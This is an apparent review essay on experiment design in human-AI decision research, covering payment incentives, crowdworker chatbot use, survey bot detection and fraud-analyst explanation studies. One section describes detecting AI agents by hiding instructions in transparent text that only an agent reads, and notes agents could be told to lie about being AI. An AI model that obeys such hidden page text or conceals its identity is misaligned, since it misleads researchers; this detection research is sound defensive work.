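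The students worked without AI, but the same bias could distort a study of AI advice. A participant might become 90% sure after reading an explanation, report 70% to be safe, and appear to have ignored good advice. Green and Chen (2019) paid participants by the Brier score, told them in a tutorial that honest estimates would pay best, and checked that they had understood. Judging by the urn experiment, this message is useful, but showing a table of payoffs beside every forecast may do harm.

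### When accepting a wrong answer is a mistake

Researchers often describe participants who accept an AI's wrong answers as biased or careless. Hullman and colleagues argue that an experiment can support this conclusion only if the researchers told participants enough for a perfectly rational person to work out the best action. Participants need to know the possible states of the world, the actions open to them and the payoff for each action in each state. They also need enough information about how what they see on screen, such as an AI's prediction, relates to the true state.

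This means judging people by what they could have known rather than by what happened. Taking an umbrella because the forecast gives a high chance of rain isn't a bad decision if the day turns out dry.

Bonus rules most directly affect the payoff. Under the 65% threshold, the participant who copied all twenty answers accepted all four errors, but she also did exactly what her pay encouraged. Accepting those errors doesn't show that she relied on the AI more than she should have, unless the researcher has some other standard in mind and told her about it. The same applies to the flat-pay maze experiments, where workers earned the same amount whichever exit they chose.

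Missing information can be just as much of a problem. Suppose an AI predicts whether twenty flights will be late, and the researcher tells participants only that it is 80% accurate. It predicts "on time" for sixteen flights and is right about fifteen, and "late" for four and is right about one. The best strategy is to answer "on time" for all twenty flights, which gets eighteen right. Participants can't work this out from the 80% figure, so a researcher who counts it as overreliance when they accept the three wrong "late" predictions is blaming them for not knowing something they had no way to know.

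Hullman and colleagues applied their standard to 46 studies from 2018 to 2021, taken from the survey *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*. Seven studied only perceptions or personal taste. In the other 39, researchers drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 of the 39 gave participants enough information to identify the best action in at least one condition, and only 7 did so in every condition. Another 4 reported too little detail to tell. In 25 of the 39, researchers also judged participants' answers by a different rule from the one that determined participants' pay. Two members of the team divided the studies between them and discussed the difficult ones. Another coder might classify a few differently, but the overall picture probably wouldn't change.

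A study that fails the standard can still be useful. If researchers randomly show some participants an explanation, and those participants accept more wrong answers than the others, the explanation caused the difference. Hullman and colleagues accept this kind of comparison but reject the further claim that either group decided badly.

One objection to spelling out the payoffs in an experiment is that real decisions rarely come with a payoff table. A doctor doesn't know what each mistake is worth in dollars, so the experiment may seem less realistic. Hullman and colleagues reply that participants who aren't told the payoff have to guess what the researcher wants, and different people will guess differently, so leaving it out doesn't give them the doctor's goals.

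In the urn experiment, students reported less honestly when they saw the payoffs in full. A study with a proper scoring rule may be able to avoid this by telling participants that an honest report pays best, without showing them the formula. Participants then know the best action but not how much effort a forecast is worth, so this works better for simple reports than for cases that take time to solve.

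In the framework of Hullman and colleagues, the rational person maximises her score, which doesn't account for effort. A participant may fall short of the best possible score simply because finding a mistake wasn't worth her effort, so a shortfall isn't clear evidence of bias.

### Paying people to solve cases themselves

*When Thinking Pays Off*, the source of the accept-or-solve rule, proposes a bonus for when ordinary pay makes accepting the AI's answer too attractive. People earn it only when they solve a case themselves and get it right. For each case she solves, a person who is right with probability P_H earns an average of P_H × θ from a bonus of θ. This offsets the effort of solving the case, valued at λ, when θ = λ/P_H. If the effort is equivalent to losing 1 cent and she is right 80% of the time, the bonus should be 1.25 cents. A larger bonus would encourage her to solve cases that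 she should leave to the AI.

The researchers tested two such bonuses with 180 people on Prolific, 60 in each of three groups. Participants had five minutes to classify up to thirty distorted photographs into sixteen categories. For each photograph, they saw the AI's answer and its confidence, then either accepted the answer or chose to classify the photograph themselves on a new screen that didn't show the AI's answer. The AI was right on about half of the photographs. Everyone had to pass a comprehension check on the payment rule and could earn at most £1.80 on top of the £1 base pay.

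| | Baseline | Static bonus | Dynamic bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay per correct answer | 6p | 3p | 3p |
| Extra for solving correctly | None | 3p on every photograph | 6p when the AI's confidence was below 50% |
| Photographs finished | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |
| Reliance: accepted without solving | 0.505 | 0.130 | 0.199 |
| Accuracy | 0.643 | 0.632 | 0.653 |
| Chose to solve, then gave the AI's answer | 0.173 | 0.454 | 0.318 |

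Both bonuses greatly reduced the number of answers people accepted outright. The published interpretation is that the dynamic bonus directed effort where it was useful and improved accuracy, while the static bonus encouraged people to game the system and reduced accuracy.

Participants could game the static bonus. If they pressed "accept", they earned 3p if the AI was right. If they pressed "solve" and entered the AI's answer from memory on the next screen, they earned 6p for the same answer. This took a few more seconds but no more thought, so accepting was never the better choice unless they were running out of time. One participant wrote that when the AI agreed with them, they "would go ahead and take the additional bonus payment."

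The bonus was also too large by the researchers' own method. They set it so that people would earn the same whether they solved every photograph they reached or accepted every AI answer, assuming that solving took 20 seconds per photograph and that people would be right half the time. In five minutes, a person could then earn 45p by solving fifteen photographs or by accepting all thirty of the AI's answers. But people in the static group finished about 27 photographs while solving most of them, so each took roughly 11 seconds. At that speed, solving would earn about 81p, nearly twice as much as accepting.

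The rise from 0.173 to 0.454 probably exaggerates how much gaming there was. The measure counts everyone who chose to solve a photograph and gave the same answer as the AI, including people who really did solve it. In the baseline group, people mostly accepted the AI's answer on photographs where it did better than humans, and solved the ones where it did worse. The static bonus got people to solve both kinds, so they would have agreed with the AI more often even without gaming. The participants' comments show that there was some gaming, but the amount can't be determined from these figures.

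Gaming also makes the fall in reliance look larger than it was, because an answer that someone copied through the "solve" screen doesn't count as reliance. Adding these copied answers to recorded reliance gives a rough estimate of how often people's final answers matched the AI's. Whether the published rates are shares of all photographs or only of those that people solved, the static bonus reduced this agreement by only about 7 to 9 percentage points, while recorded reliance fell by 37. The dynamic bonus reduced agreement by about 14 to 16 points, while recorded reliance fell by 31.

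Researchers could prevent this kind of copying by asking for an answer before showing the AI's advice, but that would change the decision they were trying to study. They could instead pay the bonus only when the participant was right and the AI was wrong. That would stop the copying, but it would also reward people for relying on the AI too little. On a yes-or-no question with 3p for a right answer and a 3p bonus for correctly disagreeing, a participant would expect to earn more by rejecting any answer she thought was less than two-thirds likely to be right. If she thought the AI had a 60% chance of being right, she would expect to earn 1.8p by accepting its answer and 2.4p by rejecting it.

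### Whether the dynamic bonus improved accuracy

The dynamic bonus group was one percentage point more accurate than the baseline group, and the paper reports this as highly significant (*t* = 5.04, *p* < .001). But the standardised difference (the gap between the averages divided by the typical spread between people) is only 0.087. With 60 people in each group, that gives a *t* of about 0.5, and chance would produce a difference at least as large more than half the time.

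The weighting described in the appendix is a likely explanation. Because some people finished more photographs than others, the researchers weighted each person by the number of photographs finished divided by *a*(1 − *a*), where *a* is the person's accuracy. Someone who finished 25 photographs with 64% accuracy has a weight of about 109, so sixty such people have a combined weight of about 6,500. If the software treated this total as the number of people in the group, a standardised difference of 0.087 would give a *t* of about 5, which is very close to the published figure. The paper doesn't describe the calculation in enough detail to confirm this, but no reasonable way of counting the data gives the published result. Even if every photograph were an independent observation, with about 1,400 to 1,500 in each group, *t* would be only about 0.6.

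Judging from the published effect size, the 95% interval for the change in accuracy runs from about a 3-point loss to a 5-point gain. The data therefore don't show that the dynamic bonus improved accuracy or that the static bonus reduced it. The same correction affects what the researchers call their core result, for the ten photographs on which humans usually outperform the AI. Accuracy on these rose from 49.9% to 57.3% with the dynamic bonus. That would be a useful improvement if real, but with 60 people per group its *t* is about 1.4, not the reported 9.69.

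The fall in reliance remains clearly significant after the correction, with a *t* of about 9 for the static bonus and 7 for the dynamic one, but the weights probably exaggerate its size. To calculate the weights for reliance, the researchers replaced *a* with the share of answers a person accepted, which gives the most weight to people who nearly always or nearly never accepted. Someone who accepted 5% of 25 answers counts more than five times as much as someone who accepted half. In the bonus groups, this pulls the average down towards the people who hardly ever accepted. Averaging the published rates for the three types of photograph, which are also weighted, gives about 0.48 for the baseline, 0.21 for the static bonus and 0.33 for the dynamic bonus. The fall is still large, but the dynamic bonus no longer appears to reduce reliance almost as much as the static one.

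Accuracy may not be the right way to rank the three rules, because people worked under a time limit. Multiplying accuracy by the number of photographs finished gives about 16.3 correct answers per person for the baseline, 17.0 for the static bonus and 15.4 for the dynamic bonus. An employer who wanted the most correct answers in five minutes would rank the dynamic bonus last, although these differences are uncertain too.

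It is also unclear whether the money itself changed people's behaviour in the dynamic group. The bonus was offered only when the AI's confidence was low, and a blue notice on the screen announced it. Participants in every group could see the AI's confidence, but only this group also saw a notice marking the cases where the AI was likely to be wrong. A fourth group with the same notice but no extra pay would show how much of the effect came from the notice.

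## What participants are paid in published studies, and what goes unreported

Many researchers don't report their payment rule, so readers can't work out how it might have affected participants. Kaur and colleagues recorded what researchers wrote about pay in 97 papers on crowdworkers making decisions with an AI's help.

The review began with the 81 studies listed in *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, which run up to 2021. A search of six conferences' proceedings for newer work on "human-AI collaboration" or "human-AI decision-making" added 86 candidates. The review excluded papers without crowdworkers, such as studies of a company's own employees, and papers on other activities, such as debugging. It appeared in January 2026, but the search ended in November 2023, so reporting may have improved since then.

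| What the researchers mention | Papers out of 97 |
|---|---|
| Base pay | 83 |
| A bonus | 52 |
| Both base pay and a bonus | 47 |
| A purpose for the incentives, such as simulating stakes | 36 |
| What the incentives may have done to the results | 12 |
| How they explained the scheme to participants | 5 |
| Nothing about incentives | 8 |

Kaur and colleagues' count of 41 papers with base pay and no bonus can't be right. If 83 papers mention base pay and 47 of those also mention a bonus, only 36 mention base pay alone. One paper is missing from the totals, since 88 describe some form of pay and 8 describe none.

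These counts cover what researchers reported, which may differ from what they did. For some of the 92 papers that don't discuss communication, researchers probably did explain the bonus clearly to participants.

### What a null result means when the pay is unclear

Kaur and colleagues quote a 2009 study by Lim, Dey and Avrahami in which participants received $1 in base pay and a $2 bonus "to motivate performance". It is unclear from that sentence alone whether a participant could miss the bonus. If everyone who finished received it, the pay was effectively a flat $3.

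If a study with the same description found no benefit from explanations, a reader who didn't know the bonus rule couldn't tell whether the explanations were unhelpful or participants had no reason to read them. The reader would also need to know how long the study took, since $3 is generous for five minutes but poor for forty, and what participants were told about the bonus before they started, since a bonus they learn about at the end can't make them more careful.

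Gaps in the reporting of pay also make studies hard to compare. When one team finds that explanations help and another finds that they don't, a difference in pay is an obvious possible cause, but readers can't check for one if either team left out its payment rule.

### Promising a bonus and then paying everyone

In a few studies, the researchers paid participants by a different rule from the one they had told them. Das and Chernova (2020), also in the review, told participants that at least the top half would receive $2 for thorough evaluations, then paid it to everyone. "At least" makes the promise literally true, but participants would still have thought that careless work could cost them $2. Johnson did something similar in the study with the pretend X-rays, paying everyone the full £4.50.

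If researchers assign a participant a confusing explanation, she may score worse through no fault of her own, and equal pay keeps her from losing money as a result. The promised bonus should still motivate participants as much as a real one would, as long as they believe the promise.

Announcing a bonus for right answers and then paying it to everyone can weaken the incentive in later studies, because researchers on Prolific or Mechanical Turk draw on the same workers. Suppose a later study offers 10 cents per right answer, and a worker who has seen earlier bonuses go to everyone thinks there is a 40% chance that this one will too. She then expects only 6 cents to depend on her answer, but the researcher will report a 10-cent incentive and won't be able to see the difference in the data. The 40% is invented, and how much trust is lost this way is an empirical question, but the direction of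 the effect seems clear. Researchers who worry about fairness could raise the base pay and then pay the bonus by the rule they announced.

### Designing the pay for one study

Kaur and colleagues used their findings to develop the Incentive-Tuning Framework, which has five steps for choosing and documenting pay. A hypothetical study might test whether highlighted words help people check an AI that reviews expense claims. Each participant judges twenty claims as allowed or not allowed, and the AI is right on sixteen. In a pilot, people who checked every claim got nineteen right. Checking added 10 seconds per claim with the highlights and 40 seconds without them.

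Step 1 is to state the purpose. The researchers want participants to check the AI's answers when checking is worthwhile. The framework also requires fair pay as a goal.

**Step 2 is to set the base pay.** Kaur and colleagues suggest looking at the minimum wage, the platform's recommended rate, the pay in similar studies and the time people take in a pilot. Careful participants without highlights needed 20 minutes, so at $12 an hour the base pay is $4. If the researchers instead timed participants who simply copied the AI and finished in under seven minutes, they would set the base pay at $1.33, which is only $4 an hour for anyone who did the job properly.

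**Step 3 is to set the bonus.** The researchers choose its size, its type, what counts as good performance and how performance turns into money. Here the bonus rewards performance, rather than being paid for finishing or awarded by lottery, and performance is measured by the accuracy of the final decision. The researchers could instead pay extra for being right when the AI is wrong. Kaur and colleagues consider this for a similar study but decide against it, because the researchers would be paying for the behaviour they want to observe. The simplest way to turn performance into money is to pay a fixed sum for every right answer, with no threshold or penalty.

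The size of the bonus is the hardest choice. The framework recommends starting from past studies and asking pilot participants whether the bonus seems fair. Neither would show whether the bonus covers the effort of checking the AI's answers. Checking gives three more right answers than copying, so the table divides the bonus for those three answers by the extra time checking takes.

| Bonus per right answer | Hourly rate for checking with highlights | Hourly rate for checking without highlights |
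|---|---|---|
| 5 cents | $2.70 | $0.68 |
| 30 cents | $16.20 | $4.05 |
| 89 cents | $48.06 | $12.02 |

If participants value their time at $12 an hour, the pattern matches the earlier example with three levels of pay. At 5 cents, checking is worthwhile for neither group. At 30 cents, it is worthwhile only for the group with highlights. At 89 cents, it is worthwhile for both, but this could cost up to $17.80 per participant. The researchers settle for 30 cents, or $6 at most, and accept that their result will apply to people with moderate reasons to be careful.

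In step 4, after the task, the researchers ask participants whether the pay was fair and whether the bonus made them try harder. Kaur and colleagues point out that the answers can help explain a disappointing result.

**Step 5 is to consider whether the pay worked and whether it had side effects.** In this study, the researchers would compare how long people in each group spent on each claim. If the group without highlights rushed, the experiment showed that highlights reduce the effort of checking enough for people to do it for 30 cents, but not that people can't find the errors without them.

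The framework has no separate step for telling participants about the pay, although its designers found that only five papers discussed doing so. Their reporting template has blanks for the purpose, the hourly rate, the average and median payout and the bonus rule, but not for what participants were told. The expense study should add a worked example and a question that participants must answer correctly before they begin.

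### What has been tested about the framework

Kaur and colleagues applied the framework to two published studies. The first paid participants £9 an hour, with no bonus, to rate forty cases of hate-speech detection. Kaur and colleagues recommended adding a flat bonus for passing comprehension checks, because the study's researchers cared about participants' opinions and didn't want to reward particular answers. The second study paid £8 an hour plus 20p per accurate response for trip-planning tasks of varying complexity. For this study, Kaur and colleagues considered higher base pay for the harder tasks, but noted that participants might find this unfair.

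Paying more for harder tasks would also make a gap between the simple-task and complex-task groups harder to interpret, because the groups would differ in both task difficulty and pay. But Kaur and colleagues argue that the extra pay would help rule out low motivation as the cause. That is true only if the extra pay exactly offsets the extra effort, and the framework includes no way to measure this.

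Neither study was run again with the new pay, so these examples show that people can use the framework but not that it improves data. Kaur and colleagues acknowledge this and propose future experiments to test the framework's effects. Researchers could give several teams the same research question, have half of them use the framework, and compare how carefully their participants worked.

### When a chatbot does the paid work

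Paying participants per completed study has always rewarded those who finish quickly. They can now do this by pasting the questions into a chatbot or handing the whole study to an AI agent that operates the browser.

An accuracy bonus doesn't solve this and may make it worse. In the expense study, suppose a chatbot is right on nineteen of the twenty claims and pasting each one in takes 10 seconds. A worker without highlights can then earn the same $16.20 an hour for checking as a worker who has them. Both groups would catch most of the AI's errors, and the researchers would conclude that highlights don't help, when they had actually compared highlights with a second AI.

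Participants whose answers don't depend on the explanation also reduce its measured effect. If they make up 20% of each group, a true benefit of 15 percentage points appears as 12, and the researchers need about 56% more participants to have the same chance of detecting it.

### How common it is

The first estimates of how often crowd workers use chatbots came from writing tasks. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023) had workers on Mechanical Turk summarise medical abstracts, and estimated from keystrokes and a text classifier that they had used a chatbot for 33% to 46% of the summaries. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) put the rate at about 30% on a similar task. Asking workers not to use chatbots and making them harder to use, for example by blocking copy and paste, cut the rate by about half.

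Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a five-minute survey about drones and privacy in July and August 2025. They suspected a participant of using a chatbot if the person both copied a long piece of the survey and pasted in outside text, pasted at least once per open-ended question, or admitted using one. They suspected four of the 50 people on Prolific (8%) and 41 of the 49 on Mechanical Turk (83.7%). They couldn't independently confirm any case, and the samples were small, but the gap is too wide to be due to chance.

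Suspected chatbot users took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for everyone else, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. They also did worse on a multiple-choice comprehension question, with 67% correct against 91%, even though three current chatbots all answered it correctly. Xu and Malkin suspect that some people used a chatbot for the written answers and clicked through the rest carelessly. That would matter a lot for explanation studies, where participants mostly answer by clicking. But 41 of the 46 suspected users came from Mechanical Turk, compared with 8 of the 153 others, so these results may mostly reflect differences between the two platforms.

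In *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026) found a higher figure for Prolific: 45% of participants in a pilot study copied or pasted something on a page with an open-ended question. This is closer to an upper limit than an estimate, because people also copy text for reasons other than using an LLM. Rilla and colleagues also warn that just expecting AI can change how participants behave, for instance when they suspect their partner in an experiment is a chatbot.

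Xu and Malkin tried to stop participants from using AI, with mixed results. On Prolific, suspected use fell from 8% to zero when they asked people to promise not to use AI, but the groups had 50 people each, so the drop could be due to chance. On Mechanical Turk, they blocked copying and pasting. Estimated chatbot use fell but was still at least 27.5%, and 29% of participants gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" to a question about data policies.

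### How well researchers can detect AI agents

Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that completed surveys and passed the usual quality checks. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that this work doesn't distinguish between people who get help from a chatbot, people who give an agent a link to a survey, and agents that maintain accounts on a platform with no human involved. They argue that maintaining an account is much harder than passing one survey, because platforms track identities and behaviour over time. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it, but the distinction is sound.

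The best measurements so far come from Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They tried twelve detection tests on 211 people in person and on a range of AI agents, and kept the five that people rarely failed but agents often failed. One of these measured typing patterns, and another hid instructions in transparent text that only an agent would read. They then gave the five tests to people on seven platforms.

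| Source of participants | Number | Failed at least one of the five tests |
|---|---|---|
| In person | 211 | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 102 | 19.6% |
| Mechanical Turk, through CloudResearch | 100 | 41.0% |

Prolific's rate wasn't significantly different from that of people in the room, which supports Rothschild and colleagues, at least for that platform. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites further supporting evidence from a study by Çelebi, Exley and colleagues, in which 98% of Prolific respondents passed a video check that only 17% of agents could pass. The Data Quality Hub, a companion site to that study, describes the check as typing four numbers shown one after another in a short video. Mechanical Turk looks much worse, and it stopped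 accepting new customers at the end of July 2026.

These rates don't capture the whole problem. Zhang and colleagues caution that their tests may miss people who write their own answers with a chatbot's help. Agents that worked alone without inside knowledge of the tests always failed, but a third of runs passed when a human assisted ChatGPT Atlas, a commercial agent. Typing tests are also little use in studies where participants only press "accept" or "reject".

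For now, asking participants not to use AI helps stop some agents from completing surveys. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin told three commercial agents to fill in their survey. When it included a request not to use AI, Claude refused all thirty times and Perplexity completed seven of thirty attempts. Gemini refused every version of the survey. When Claude and Perplexity finished a survey, they nearly always disclosed that they were AI. A participant could instruct an agent to lie, so this won't catch everyone.

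Researchers also have to decide whether to pay people they suspect of cheating. *An Investigation on How AI-Generated Responses Affect Software Engineering Surveys* (2025) calls for explicit procedures for such cases, after AI-generated answers turned up in two surveys on Prolific. Xu and Malkin paid everyone, which removes any financial penalty for cheating. But at the 2.4% error rate Zhang and colleagues measured, refusing to pay would penalise about five honest people in a study of 200. Researchers can protect those people by paying for suspected answers but leaving them out of the analysis, provided they report how many they excluded and why.

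The cost of computing also gives some protection against automated answers. *Dynamic Optical Test for Bot Identification (DOT-BI)* (2025) notes that automation is profitable when computing costs less than the payout. An expert who knew all the tests in advance built an agent that Zhang and colleagues never caught, but each run cost $6.23 and the survey paid $1. The expense study would pay $8.80 to anyone who copied all the AI's answers. A bonus large enough to make honest participants check the AI could therefore also make an undetectable agent worth running.

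## Tests with professionals on their own tasks

Some researchers avoid the problems of crowdwork by recruiting people who do the task for a living. But they usually give them past cases, so a mistake still harms nobody.

The results conflict here too, most clearly between two experiments on fraud detection. In both, the same three analysts reviewed purchases from the same online merchant with the same kinds of explanation.

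### Three fraud analysts, tested twice

The merchant's AI gives each purchase a fraud score from 0 to 1,000. The system approves purchases that score below 500 and declines those above 617. Analysts review most of the rest, so they mainly see purchases that the AI can't clearly classify as fraudulent or legitimate.

Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, showed the analysts past purchases in three stages. In the first stage, the analysts saw only the purchase details, such as the delivery address and the card's history. In the second they also saw the AI's score, and in the third they saw an explanation of the score as well. The explanation listed the six features that had moved the score most, in red if they pointed towards fraud and in green if they pointed away from it. The researchers compared LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter as methods of choosing these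 features.

| What the analysts saw | Purchases | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Genuine purchases declined | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details only | 200 | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 s |
| Details and score | 200 | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 s |
| Score and LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 s |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 s |
| Score and SHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 s |

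The score made the analysts faster but less accurate, and explanations seemed to recover some of the lost accuracy. The analysts were still most accurate with no AI at all, although this experiment is sometimes cited as evidence that explanations help. Jesus and colleagues report that the improvement over the score alone wasn't statistically significant, but pooling the three kinds of explanation gives a *p*-value of roughly .06, and they had set their threshold at .10.

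In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2024) mistakenly describe the earlier improvement as significant. But they had good reasons to doubt that it would carry over to the analysts' daily work, and they redesigned the experiment to resemble that work more closely.

| | Original experiment | Redesigned experiment |
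|---|---|---|
| Share of purchases that were frauds | 50%, set by the researchers | 15%, the actual rate among reviewed purchases |
| Main measure of correctness | Accuracy and related error rates | Money lost through wrong decisions |
| Analysts' options | Approve or decline | Approve, decline or escalate to a senior analyst |
| Explanations | LIME, SHAP, TreeInterpreter | The same three, plus random and irrelevant ones |
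| Purchases in each condition | 200 or 300 | 500 |

### What a wrong decision costs the merchant

Accuracy treats a blocked $20 order and a stolen $1,000 laptop as equally serious. Amarasinghe and colleagues instead used Percent Dollar Regret, which is the revenue lost through wrong decisions as a percentage of what perfect decisions would have earned. They estimated the costs from the merchant's data and from conversations with the analysts. For every dollar of the purchase price:

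- Approving a genuine purchase is worth $4, which is the sale itself plus $3 of future business from the customer.
- Declining a genuine purchase loses 80 cents on average, because the merchant has a 50% chance of losing the $1 sale and a 10% chance of losing the $3 of future business.
- Approving a fraud loses $3, which covers the goods, the card company's charges and longer-term harm such as attracting more fraud.
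- Declining a fraud neither gains nor loses anything.

The measure is then:

Regret = (0.8 × value of genuine purchases declined + 3 × value of frauds approved) ÷ (4 × value of all genuine purchases)

(The researchers print the weight for a missed fraud as −3, but it has to be +3 for the formula to count it as a loss.)

Suppose an analyst reviews two purchases, a fraudulent one for a $20 phone case and a genuine one for a $1,000 laptop. Perfect decisions would earn $4,000, all of it from the laptop customer. If she approves both, she loses $60 on the phone case, for a regret of 1.5%. If she declines both, she loses $800 on the laptop, for a regret of 20%. She makes one mistake either way, so her accuracy is 50%.

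The measure also changes when an analyst should decline a purchase. To maximise accuracy, she should decline when fraud is more likely than not. To minimise regret, she should decline whenever the chance of fraud is above 0.8 ÷ 3.8, or about 21%, because a missed fraud costs nearly four times as much as a blocked sale of the same price. She should therefore approve a purchase with a 30% chance of fraud if she is maximising accuracy, but decline it if she is minimising regret.

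Some of these costs are mostly guesses. For instance, the researchers couldn't tell from the data how often a declined customer pays with another card, so they assumed that it happens half the time. In an earlier version of the paper, Amarasinghe and colleagues tried other plausible values and found no combination that produced a significant difference in regret between conditions.

### Real explanations, random ones and none

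| What the analysts saw | Regret | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Average time | Escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 79.2 s | 5.9% |
| Details and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 51.3 s | 2.2% |
| Score and SHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 67.3 s | 3.2% |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 65.6 s | 2.8% |
| Score and LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 57.7 s | 2.6% |
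| Score and random explanation | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 56.3 s | 1.2% |
| Score and irrelevant explanation | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 62.2 s | 1.6% |

The score alone raised accuracy by nearly 6 percentage points (*p* = .03) but barely changed regret. The analysts declined fewer genuine purchases, a cheaper mistake than missing a fraud, but caught about the same share of frauds as before.

LIME had the highest accuracy but also the highest regret. With LIME, the analysts caught the same share of frauds as with random explanations and declined fewer genuine purchases, so their mistakes must have been on more expensive purchases. Each condition had only about 75 frauds, so a few large purchases could have changed the ranking.

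None of the explanations significantly improved regret, accuracy or any error rate compared with the score alone. SHAP and TreeInterpreter significantly slowed the analysts, by about 15 seconds per purchase.

The random and irrelevant explanations served as placebos, because a real explanation might help only by making an analyst stop and think, as any list of features could. The random explanations listed features picked at random from those available to the AI, while the irrelevant ones listed facts such as the second at which the customer paid or whether the price contained a 4. Regret with these placebos was 9.0% and 9.7%, no worse than with the real explanations.

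The analysts rated the information as much poorer when the explanations were random or irrelevant, but their decisions were about as good. Real explanations made them more confident without improving their decisions. They said they were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone and of between 27% and 36% with real explanations.

The real explanations may also have explained less than their name suggests. Jesus and colleagues found that LIME and TreeInterpreter agreed on only 23.5% of the features they listed for the same purchase, so they can't both have fully explained the AI's score.

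Most of the time saving from the score depends on an assumption. The researchers added ten minutes for every escalated purchase to represent the senior analyst's work. The score reduced escalations by 3.7 percentage points, which accounts for 22 of the 28 seconds saved per purchase. The analysts themselves spent only about 6 seconds less on each purchase.

A null result from 500 purchases per condition also doesn't rule out a modest benefit. Judging from the sample sizes, the difference between the score alone and any one explanation is uncertain by about 5 points in either direction for accuracy, and by about 16 points for the share of frauds caught. The analysts caught fewer frauds with every explanation than with the score alone, but they also caught fewer with the placebos, so the content of the explanations probably wasn't the cause.

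### How the fraud rate affects the comparison

Amarasinghe and colleagues conclude that small design choices can lead to very different results. That is plausible, but they changed several things at once, so their experiment can't show which choice mattered. Readers can use the published error rates to check some of the possibilities.

The money-based measure can't explain why explanations stopped looking better than the score alone, because accuracy, the original measure, showed no improvement either. Nor can the placebo conditions, because the analysts did them last. The larger sample makes the estimates more precise but shouldn't move them in a particular direction. The analysts escalated few purchases, so the extra option to escalate probably had little direct effect, although it may have removed some of the hardest cases.

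The fraud rate is a better candidate, because it changes accuracy even if the analysts behave the same way. Someone who approves every purchase is 50% accurate when half of them are frauds and 85% accurate when 15% are. (That 85% is higher than the analysts achieved in any condition of the redesigned experiment. But approving everything would give a regret of about 13%, worse than in any condition, if frauds and genuine purchases cost the same on average.) Accuracy at a fraud rate of 15% is 0.85 × the share of genuine purchases approved + 0.15 × the share of frauds caught. Applying this formula to the original experiment's error rates gives the accuracy it would have found at the realistic fraud rate.

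| What the analysts saw | Original accuracy, 50% fraud | Same behaviour at 15% fraud | Redesigned experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Details only | 62.0% | 77.0% | 76.6% |
| Details and score | 51.0% | 72.1% | 82.2% |
| Score and LIME | 58.6% | 80.5% | 83.2% |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 78.1% | 80.9% |
| Score and SHAP | 59.7% | 79.5% | 81.9% |

The adjustment changes one of the original conclusions. When half the purchases were frauds, the analysts were most accurate with purchase details alone, but at the realistic fraud rate they would have been slightly more accurate with explanations. This is because they blocked fewer legitimate sales but missed more frauds when they had explanations, and missed frauds reduce overall accuracy less when frauds are rare.

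After the adjustment, the two experiments have nearly the same accuracy in four of the five conditions. In the fifth, the score without an explanation, accuracy is 10 points higher in the redesigned experiment. If this were the only comparison, a gap that large would occur by chance only about one time in a hundred, but it is the largest of five, so chance is more likely than that figure suggests. The experiments therefore seem to differ less in their results for explanations than in their results for the score alone, which was the baseline.

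In the original experiment's score-only condition, the three analysts also agreed with one another no more than chance would predict. Agreement was measured on a small set of purchases that all three reviewed in each condition, and Jesus and colleagues suggest that this set was too small. Whatever the reason, comparison with such an unusually poor result made the explanations look good.

The artificial fraud rate may also have changed how the analysts worked. They were used to a rate of about 15%, and in the original experiment they got no feedback to correct this expectation. The error rates imply that, with details only, they declined about 26% of purchases in the original experiment and 22% in the redesigned one, even though frauds were more than three times as common in the original. They seem to have kept working as if most purchases were genuine, and so missed most of the frauds. This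 could explain the low accuracy overall, but not why the score in particular made their performance so much worse.

The analysts in the redesigned experiment had also already taken part in the original one and practised using the score and the explanations. The researchers don't include this difference in their list of changes. Separating any effect of this experience from that of the fraud rate would require new analysts, some seeing 50% fraud and others 15%.

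### How the experiment differed from a working day

The company had only three analysts with the right expertise, and all of them took part, so the researchers randomised purchases rather than people. This was enough to compare conditions for these three analysts, and the slowdown remained when the researchers allowed for differences between them. However, the study provides little evidence of how other analysts would respond.

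A more serious problem is that the analysts always saw the conditions in the same order, with purchase details first, then the score, then SHAP, and finally the random and irrelevant explanations. Their approval rate rose from 72% with details only to 81% with the score and almost 86% with the random and irrelevant explanations. They may have been responding to what was on the screen, learning how rare fraud was, or getting tired. If they became less careful over time, this could have hidden a benefit from the explanations.

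In interviews after the experiment, the analysts told Amarasinghe and colleagues that they had reviewed the purchases as they would for a client. But one found the experiment much less stressful than real work because there were fewer purchases to review in the time available. At work, managers also give analysts goals that change. For example, the required speed may be different around Black Friday. Analysts at work also find out about cases they got wrong, which might teach them when an explanation is worth reading.

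The analysts treated the explanations differently. One stopped using them when they didn't make sense, which saved time, while another read them carefully and double-checked them. The researchers suspect that at least some of this checking wouldn't happen in live work, so the experiment may exaggerate how closely busy analysts would read explanations and how much the explanations would slow them down. The purchases were also from 2019, so the analysts' decisions couldn't block a real customer's order or let a fraudulent one through.

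### Heatmaps for factory workers and radiologists

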